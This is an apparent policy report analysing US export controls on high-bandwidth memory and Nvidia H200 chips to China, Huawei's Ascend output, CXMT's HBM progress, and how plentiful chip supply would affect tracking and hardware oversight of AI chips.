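US limits on HBM exports to China probably reduced the number and quality of AI chips that Chinese companies could make in 2026. They had less effect in 2025, when Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was still using stockpiled memory. It is hard to say how many chips the limits prevented, because a worldwide memory shortage and other export controls held back output at the same time.

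### What the rule covers

The controls are part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which the US Commerce Department announced on December 2. Exporters had until December 31 to comply with the HBM provisions, and have since needed a licence to send HBM to China, to any other place under a US arms embargo, or to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

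The rule applies to HBM stacks that can move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of their area, or 220 gigabytes a second for a stack measuring 10 by 11 millimetres. Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, imply about 400 gigabytes a second per stack. The rule therefore covers a 10-by-11-millimetre stack even if it is HBM2E, the older memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled.

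By default, officials refuse licences for sales to Chinese-owned buyers and grant them for sales to foreign companies' sites in China. The rule doesn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor, because other rules govern finished AI chips. It therefore restricts Chinese companies that design AI chips more than those that buy them from Nvidia.

An exception lets US and allied companies send slower HBM, below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, to packaging firms in China without a licence. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip must normally be too weak to count as an advanced AI chip. If a Chinese-owned firm does the packaging, it must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks in them. If more than 1 percent of the stacks are missing and the exporter can't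 explain why, it must report the gap within 60 days.

US export controls can also cover the HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. Under foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that the HBM controls apply to foreign-made memory under these rules. American tools are so common in chip factories that, in a related provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes any chip was made with at least one.

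The same rule restricted some of the machines China would need to make its own HBM, including tools for etching and exposing through-silicon vias (TSVs).

Later changes have mostly concerned finished chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends AI chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make on their customers. A separate 2026 rule set terms for selling Nvidia's H200, including its HBM, to China.

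### Why choose memory?

Controls from October 2022 and October 2023 had already restricted finished AI chips and the machines for making advanced logic. But a Chinese designer could still buy HBM abroad and package it with logic dies from a Chinese factory. The 2024 rule was meant to stop those purchases.

HBM also has very few sellers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with an index that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to a market with about 2.4 firms of equal size.

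The rule's stated aim was to stop China from producing advanced AI chips that contain HBM. It failed by that standard, because Huawei made more than 600,000 910Cs in 2025. A fairer test is whether Chinese companies made fewer or worse chips than they would have with free access to foreign HBM. We can't tell from chip counts whether the controls achieved their wider purpose of slowing China's military modernisation and limiting its use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance.

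### How many chips did Huawei make?

Huawei accounts for roughly 80 percent of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips, so most estimates focus on its Ascend line. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (September 2025) compared Huawei's supplies of logic dies and HBM. They estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascends in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024, and rejected a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. For 2026, they expected Chinese factories to supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM.

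Epoch AI estimated a similar total for 2025, about 800,000, but a much higher one for 2026. It reached the 2026 figure by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
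| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans. The smuggling figures are speculative.

The two estimates of how many chips Chinese HBM could support are close, but they aren't independent. Epoch AI took its figures for Chinese HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' work.

Later reports suggest that 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, November 25, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM, without naming the supplier.

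Patel and colleagues were probably wrong that total output would fall in 2026, because Huawei designed the 950PR around more plentiful memory. They had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Huawei intends it for the first stage of inference, when the chip reads the user's prompt. The second stage, writing the answer, needs faster memory, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

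Huawei's total computing power therefore grew more slowly than its number of chips. Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100 and a 910C at about 0.8 of one. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, total computing power rose about 50 percent in 2026, while the number of chips rose almost 90 percent. Huawei's 2026 output equaled about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

### Was memory or logic the limit?

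The evidence that memory limited Huawei is stronger for 2026 than for 2025. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 with enough HBM for all its logic dies, 46 percent more than their estimate of actual output. But in Epoch AI's model, Huawei entered 2026 with enough unused HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. If so, either Huawei was rationing its memory or something else limited production in 2025.

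Beijing's trade requests and Chinese companies' prices also point to a memory shortage. During trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but not the limits on TSMC's services or lithography machines. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026 as memory costs rose. HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. But memory prices were rising worldwide, so the controls were not the only cause.

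Logic dies limited Huawei's chip production less than HBM did, but they were not abundant. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC in breach of export controls, and Patel and colleagues expected those to run out by mid-2026. After that, Huawei would depend mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

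That figure depends heavily on yield. About 80 of the 910C's large logic dies fit on a wafer, and each chip needs two. At a yield of 40 percent, 5 million chips would take about 26,000 wafers a month, or 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity. At 20 percent, they would take about 52,000 and leave little capacity for phones or other AI chips.

SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished chip, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware also reported that Cambricon's target of 500,000 AI chips in 2026 depended on SMIC's capacity and yield as well as on memory. Huawei shrank each logic die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950, probably to improve yields.

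Epoch AI expects weaker chip performance to account for a larger share of Huawei's gap with Nvidia by 2028, and the HBM shortage to account for a smaller share. The table compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

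As Chinese factories make more HBM, the memory gap shrinks. But Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, partly because SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to match TSMC's newest processes. Lithography controls may therefore come to matter more than they do now, although the memory gap would still be large.

### What if China could have bought HBM?

Comparing 5 million potential chips with actual output would greatly overstate the effect of the controls. Five million 910Cs would need 640 million gigabytes of HBM. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, that would cost $7.7 billion to $9.6 billion, or 22 to 27 percent of worldwide HBM spending in 2025. By 2026 the three big HBM makers had sold nearly everything they could produce, so even without the controls Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia, Google and others for that memory.

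Huawei could still have bought some HBM if exports had not been cut off. Samsung had been selling HBM to China while it struggled to win Nvidia's approval, and it would probably have continued in 2025. Huawei might then have paired more of its logic dies with HBM and relied less on the 950PR.

Early signs that controls were coming, and the month between their announcement and the compliance date, gave Chinese companies time to stockpile enough HBM for one to two million Ascend chips. This delayed most of the controls' effect until 2026, when the worldwide shortage also made HBM hard to get.

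Other controls affect the comparison in both directions. If China could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely, its AI developers would have needed Huawei's less. If Huawei had still had access to TSMC, it would have had more logic dies and needed even more HBM. The available estimates don't separate these effects, so they can't reliably show how many chips were lost to the HBM controls alone.

### Do the controls create rival suppliers?

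Critics argue that denying China foreign components encourages it to build a rival supply chain, which would eventually leave the United States with less influence. Dean Ball, who would rather have private bodies certify AI developers, sees shortcomings in relying on compute governance during the transition to advanced AI, though he does not reject it outright (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

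When the US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the HBM controls, it acknowledged that China had reacted this way to earlier limits, building alternative factories and funding its own equipment makers. But it also pointed out that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades.

Supporters of the controls reply that memory manufacturing takes years to copy. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the best test of both arguments. It was founded in 2016, according to SemiAnalysis, and received $2 billion from a Chinese state fund launched in May 2024. By 2025 it was making DDR5 and was a couple of years behind the leading firms in ordinary memory. It would very likely have kept growing without the HBM controls.

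HBM has been harder for CXMT. The company postponed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of the more advanced HBM3E. In late October, Popa reported that only 20 to 30 percent of this HBM3E worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In testing, it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production within two months, and mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

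At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT would have to start nearly three times as many HBM units as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. These problems support the argument that HBM is slow to copy, although part of the delay may come from US limits on equipment.

CXMT's customers provide evidence for the critics. Chinese chip designers were testing CXMT's HBM3E even though it would probably cost more than foreign HBM and perform worse. They would have had much less reason to do so if they could have bought from SK Hynix. The controls have therefore given CXMT customers who will tolerate its early failures, which should help it improve.

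CXMT was also turning to custom DRAM with memory cells in several layers to get around its lack of HBM equipment, according to Sohail (2026) in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*. Wang (2026) reported in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs* that the company wanted to use the worldwide shortage to win customers abroad and was suing the Pentagon to get off a list of Chinese military companies.

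So far, the controls have held back China's AI chips because CXMT has not been able to replace foreign HBM fast enough, but that may change. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. If CXMT achieves this with good yields, US control over memory exports will matter much less to China. However, Epoch AI estimates that even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

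### Why the United States needs other governments

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix and Samsung took 83 percent of the world's HBM revenue, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Popa. Micron, the only large American maker, had about 18 percent (the shares are rounded). The United States can threaten to penalize Korean companies, but Korean authorities are better placed to inspect their records and investigate suspicious sales. For this reason, Patel and colleagues considered Korean cooperation critical.

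Taiwan matters because TSMC could make far better logic dies for Huawei than SMIC can. Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 used dies it had obtained from TSMC, even though US rules already prohibited the sales.

Japan and the Netherlands matter mainly because of their equipment makers. The rule exempts many tool exports from allied countries because their governments can impose their own controls. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often follow new US controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. As of September 2025, CXMT was not on the US Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, and could still buy leading tools for making TSVs from Japanese suppliers.

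Epoch AI also found gaps in the equipment controls. US controls cover TSV etching tools from the American firm Lam Research but not those from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. They also do not cover the Dutch firm Besi's machines for bonding dies without solder. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Besi's machines could also help Huawei stack logic dies, which it plans to do in its Ascend chips from 2030 to make up for SMIC's older manufacturing processes.

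## What happened when an export rule asked whether chips were scarce?

In January 2026 the United States began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, on condition that the sales did not leave US customers with fewer chips. There is little sign that this condition affected how many chips China got. US officials approved about ten Chinese buyers within months, but the Chinese government let in only small numbers of the chips, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

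### What exporters had to certify

The H200 came out in 2024 and is one generation older than Blackwell. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, officials had refused licences for these sales by default.

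The rule covers chips with less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a total processing performance score below 21,000. The score is a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The H200 qualifies with a score of about 15,800, but the B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds the limit at about 36,000.

Exporters had to certify that their exports would not cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. They also had to certify that foundry capacity (production at contract chipmakers such as TSMC) that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users "will not be diverted" to make chips for China.

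The rule also caps the total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau at 50 percent of what US customers have received of the same model for domestic use. IFP estimated the cap for the H200 by assuming that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million worldwide and that three-quarters went to the United States. Half of the US share is roughly 790,000 chips. Allowing for errors and for AMD's MI325X, which also qualifies, IFP put the upper limit at about one million. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January.

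Only exports from the US qualify, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. An independent US laboratory tests a sample there, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. The law firm Baker McKenzie links the tariff to Trump's earlier promise that the government would get a quarter of the revenue.

The rule gives no method for measuring delay or diversion, and officials can check the certifications "using any methods" they consider appropriate. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advised exporters that they would probably need written assurances or analyses, backed by production forecasts and records of how fully factories were running. Nvidia could supply its own order book, but it could not know what TSMC or SK Hynix would do with capacity that Nvidia gave up.

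### Who would have got the chip instead?

In March 2026 IFP proposed a method, with separate tests for chips already in stock and chips not yet made. Selling a chip from stock takes it from US customers if at least one of them would have bought it at the price offered to China. Making a new chip for China takes capacity from US customers if three things are true:

- The chip needs at least one of the same inputs as chips for US customers.
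- At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
- The scarce input would otherwise have gone into chips for US customers.

Nvidia's H200 and B200 use the same eight-layer HBM3E stack, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. Google's TPU v7 uses the same type of stack. Nvidia's Rubin needs HBM4, but SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both types with the same manufacturing process. Orders for H200s can therefore reduce the supply of Rubins too, but this takes longer because the memory makers have to change what they produce.

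Making H200s could also reduce the supply of logic wafers for Rubin. The H200 uses a 4-nanometre process and Rubin a 3-nanometre one, but 85 to 90 percent of TSMC's tools work for both. TSMC had been converting older lines to 3-nanometre production, and a long run of H200s could delay the conversion.

Memory, packaging and logic were all scarce in early 2026, so the second condition was easy to meet. The third is harder to prove, because a stack that doesn't go to China could go to a customer in Europe or the Gulf. IFP's evidence is that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and that Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to Rubin in March to meet US demand.

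### Old stock and new production

IFP found weak evidence that selling existing H200s would take chips from US customers, but strong evidence that making new ones would.

Few US companies appeared to want the roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock in late 2025, at least at the going price. Combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen by more than 80 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But H200s already in data centres were fully used, and rental prices had risen.

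Price differences complicate the test. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered chips at about $27,000 each, while US online sellers charged $30,000 to $34,000, though some buyers could get H200s for $17,000 to $19,000. A US company that had turned down a chip at $32,000 might have bought it at $27,000. Selling that chip to China would be a diversion under IFP's definition, but it might not be under the rule's wording, because the company had placed no order that could be delayed. IFP concluded that officials needed Nvidia's private data on orders and prices to decide, and listed questions for them to ask.

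The evidence was clearer for new chips. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s between January and early March, then paused while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. In mid-March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said production would restart. IFP judged that the 250,000 chips had probably used capacity that would otherwise have served US customers.

But an exporter certifies supply when it applies for a licence, and by then it may already have made the chips. If officials had refused to license those 250,000 H200s in May, the chips would have stayed in storage, and the refusal would not have freed any memory for Blackwells. The H200s would also have counted as existing stock, for which the evidence of diversion is weak. To protect scarce memory, officials would have to review production before it started.

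### What 100,000 H200s could cost

IFP's main calculation converts H200s into the B200s that Nvidia could have made from the same memory. An H200 uses six HBM stacks and a B200 uses eight:

B200s displaced = 100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion, so:

computing power lost ÷ computing power exported = (75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) = 1.7

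At that ratio, the United States would give up the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s so that China could have 100,000 H200s, which run 8-bit calculations at the same speed as H100s.

This is an upper limit because IFP assumes that memory makers cannot produce any extra HBM3E and that every displaced chip would have gone to a US customer. The loss is also temporary, since Nvidia can build the missing B200s when more memory arrives.

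The table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. The logic row assumes equal yields and counts one large die for an H200 and two of similar size for a B200.

| What limits output, and who would have got the B200s | B200s lost to US customers | Power lost ÷ power exported |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, with no extra supply; all to US customers | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| Memory, with no extra supply; three-quarters to US customers | 56,000 | 1.3 |
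| Memory, but makers produce half the needed stacks as extra; all to US customers | 37,500 | 0.9 |
| Memory, with half the stacks extra; three-quarters to US customers | 28,000 | 0.6 |
| Logic dies; all to US customers | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| Packaging lines that only Blackwell uses | 0 | 0 |

If memory supply limits chip production and all the displaced chips were meant for US customers, China gains as much computing power as the United States loses when about 41 percent of the memory stacks come from extra production. Above that share, China gains more than the United States loses.

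The last row is possible because H200s use CoWoS-S packaging and Blackwells use CoWoS-L. Industry sources told IFP that Amkor, rather than TSMC, was packaging most of the H200s for China. If a shortage of CoWoS-L lines had been limiting Blackwell production, cancelling H200s would have freed memory without producing more B200s. Google could still have used that memory for its TPU v7, which needs CoWoS-S.

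Memory makers had sold all the HBM they could produce in 2026, so the first two rows are closest to the conditions of that spring. But a ratio of 1.3 is easier to defend than 1.7, because some of the displaced chips would have gone to other countries. Even a small amount of extra memory would bring the ratio closer to 1.

IFP's ratios are higher for some other chips, at nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3 and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. IFP counts every stack equally, although these three chips use 12-layer stacks and the H200 uses eight-layer ones. If memory dies are the scarce part, counting dies instead of stacks lowers the ratios by a third, to about 1.3 and 1.7.

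The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 could have displaced up to 187,500 B200s. That is about 5 percent of the 3.6 million Blackwells on order in late 2025, enough to delay some customers but not to explain the backlog.

### The case for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, argued that controlled sales of H200s would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Huang said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei or to adapt their software to Huawei's chips.

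The argument is strongest for old stock. Nvidia had 700,000 unsold chips, worth about $19 billion at $27,000 each. US customers were buying few of them, and the memory inside the chips could not go into anything else.

Beijing's response also supports the argument. Chinese officials held back imports of H200s despite strong demand. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes this to their wish to build demand for Chinese chips. They would have had less reason to hold back H200s if the chips posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers.

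Opponents focus on what China's AI developers would gain. IFP calculated that one million H200s would give them about four times as much computing power as Chinese factories could supply in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output imply that Chinese industry made the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s that year. By that estimate, one million H200s would roughly double China's new supply, a smaller gain than IFP calculated.

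A supply test can't settle this disagreement, because exporting unwanted stock could help Chinese developers catch up with American ones without harming US customers.

### Many licences, few deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that his description covered Hong Kong as well as mainland China.

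China had set up its own approval process. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relayed a report in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. US officials had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, also reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance abroad.

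About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The table compares the quantities at each stage.

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January | More than 2 million |
| Estimated US cap | 790,000 to 1 million |
| Chinese import approvals expected in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
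| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 |
| Received by each of several large Chinese companies | About 10,000 |

Weak demand does not explain the small deliveries. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong contain 3.6 million HBM stacks, enough for 450,000 B200s. Many of the chips may have come from Nvidia's old stock, so Nvidia may not have been able to use their memory for Blackwells. Neither country got any computing power from the chips while they sat in storage.

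On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its sales forecast. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stored chips as sold, or the storage figure, which comes from anonymous sources, may be wrong.

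Kress did not explain the halt. Huang had resigned the week before, and the Commerce Department had just issued its rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". None of this suggests that the supply conditions caused the halt.

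Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials applied those conditions, because the Commerce Department gave Congress its list of applications in confidence. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. If so, staff may have had little time to check claims about factory capacity.

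Chinese companies could also use scarce capacity without buying H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export limits. The January rule's supply conditions apply only to licence applications for the chips it covers, so Nvidia could apparently fill these far larger orders without certifying anything about US supply.

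### From supply tests to a ban

Congress considered giving US buyers priority before the Commerce Department did. The GAIN AI Act, which failed to pass in late 2025, included a fair-pricing provision to stop sellers from offering Chinese customers better terms. IFP counts the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of the same effort to protect US customers' access to chips.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill: AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Together, they would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

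AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 under case-by-case review (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on December 3. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed.

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported on December 8 that the House text included all three bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributed the bills' momentum to criticism of Huang from both parties and to doubts about whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed export laws.

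The Blackwell ban depends on how powerful a chip is, so it would apply whether or not chips were scarce. The January rule's supply conditions weaken as shortages ease. Once memory makers can produce extra stacks for every H200, exports take nothing from US customers, and an exporter can truthfully certify this even for a very large order. Only the rule's other conditions would then restrict sales, mainly the performance limits, the 50 percent cap and the checks on buyers.

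A memory shortage could keep the supply conditions relevant after packaging and logic become easier to get. But the H200's memory, HBM3E, may become easier to get before HBM as a whole does, because US chip designers are moving to HBM4. Officials would then have to decide whether a spare HBM3E stack was truly surplus or had used wafers that SK Hynix or Micron could have made into HBM4.

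## Would plentiful supply make oversight harder?

Plentiful supply would make AI chips harder to track, because more of them would go to more buyers. It would also speed up the replacement of today's chips with chips designed for oversight, but only once such chips are on sale. If the shortage ends before then, the world will have many more chips without oversight features.

### Few suppliers, with or without a queue

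Governments that oversee AI through suppliers need a few firms to make most of a component, and that concentration can continue after a shortage ends. In late 2026, orders for HBM exceeded supply and three companies made most of it, but the same three also dominated memory during the glut of 2022–23. Similarly, ASML would still be the only maker of EUV machines even if it had enough for every customer.

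Akimitsu's figure of 4,174 for HBM is a score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the standard measure of market concentration:

index = sum of (each firm's market share in percent)²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. In July 2026, Akimitsu put advanced packaging at 8,100 and cloud computing at 1,410.

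The packaging figure is the square of TSMC's estimated 90 percent share. Akimitsu leaves out the other 10 percent, in effect assuming that it is split among many tiny firms. The table shows how the index would change if outside firms took a quarter of the market.

| TSMC's share | Who has the rest | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Many tiny firms | 8,100 |
| 75% | One competitor | 6,250 |
| 75% | Five equal competitors | 5,750 |
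| 75% | Many tiny firms | 5,625 |

In all three cases, packaging would still score more than three times the 1,800 threshold. TSMC's share would have to fall to about 42 percent for packaging to drop below it.

Outside firms may already have close to a quarter of the industry's CoWoS capacity. The figures TrendForce reported in June 2026 imply that their share would be 26 to 33 percent that year, although some of them do only part of the CoWoS process.

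The number of firms can matter more to a regulator than the concentration index. If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each had a third of the HBM market, the index would fall to 3,333, but a regulator would still need records from the same three companies. In packaging, a regulator who inspected only TSMC would miss a tenth of the output if TSMC's share were 90 percent, and a quarter if it were 75 percent.

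Shortages can reduce concentration, because unmet orders attract new suppliers, as they did in packaging. Plentiful supply can then drive some of them out. Akimitsu describes this in the market for gallium, a metal that some chips need. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and China now makes about 99 percent of the world's primary supply.

### More chips and more owners

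Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

Even if governments can find almost all chips, the chips they miss may be enough to train a powerful model. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1 percent would be 150,000. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year for two years, 1 percent would be about 940,000.

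Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated during the shortage. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The shortage probably contributed, because large companies can pay deposits and order years ahead, but they also had more money to spend on data centres.

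Barnett recommends limiting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly and giving them access through cloud companies instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. Small buyers struggle to get chips during a shortage even without such limits, but governments would have to impose the limits once chips are plentiful.

Cutting off a buyer also works better in a shortage. A company that loses its supplier has trouble finding another, because every seller already has a queue. With plentiful supply, the company could buy or rent replacements cheaply. Buyers are more likely to accept conditions such as location checks if they would lose their place in the queue by refusing.

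### Why suppliers resist changes during a shortage

Scarcity raises chip prices in places such as mainland China, which makes smuggling more profitable. Trade restrictions also raise those prices, so more production elsewhere would not remove all of the smugglers' profit.

Adding oversight features also costs more when factories are full. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a rough guess of the extra cost AI developers would tolerate: 1 to 2 percent normally, 5 percent if regulations required the features, and 20 percent with strong support from political leaders. These figures cover higher data-centre costs, but a supplier may worry more about losing output.

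Suppose a new security circuit lowers the yield of logic dies from 80 to 76 percent. A designer that had been making 1 million chips a quarter would now get 950,000 from the same wafers. If logic wafers limited output and each chip sold for $30,000, the designer would lose $1.5 billion in sales. With spare factory capacity, it could make up the difference with about 2,200 more wafers, assuming each has room for 30 chips, as in the earlier example. At $20,000 each, those wafers would cost about $44 million.

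The yield loss might be temporary, but the designer would also need engineers, test wafers and factory time to develop the new chip. During a shortage, it could use all of these for chips that customers have already ordered.

Petrie and Aarne also consider adding the features to existing machines. One option is to replace the network card, which moves data between servers, with a version that can monitor the AI chip. This would need less help from the AI chip's designer, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 100,000 new cards, and networking chips have been scarce too. Updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, needs no new parts but protects less well against someone with physical access to the chip.

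### How long old chips stay important

If the world's total computing power grows g-fold a year and nobody retires any chips, the share that comes from today's chips is:

share after n years = 1 ÷ gⁿ

| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 1% |

The highest growth rate is an earlier Epoch AI estimate for total computing power since 2022. The middle rate is Epoch AI's figure for quarterly sales growth since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total computing power will eventually match it. The lowest rate is an assumption about what a long shortage might do. The 2.5-fold growth happened while components were scarce, so growth could be faster if the shortage eases.

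Owners retire some chips, which lowers these shares, but a shortage encourages them to keep old chips running. The mix of chips sold changes much faster than the mix in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100 had fallen below 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, but customers were still using the H100s they had bought.

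The calculation above assumes that every new chip has oversight features from today. If the first chips with these features go on sale in two years, faster growth also has a drawback, because more chips without them will be sold in the meantime.

| | 1.5-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power without the features when they go on sale | 2.25 times today's total | 6.25 times today's total |
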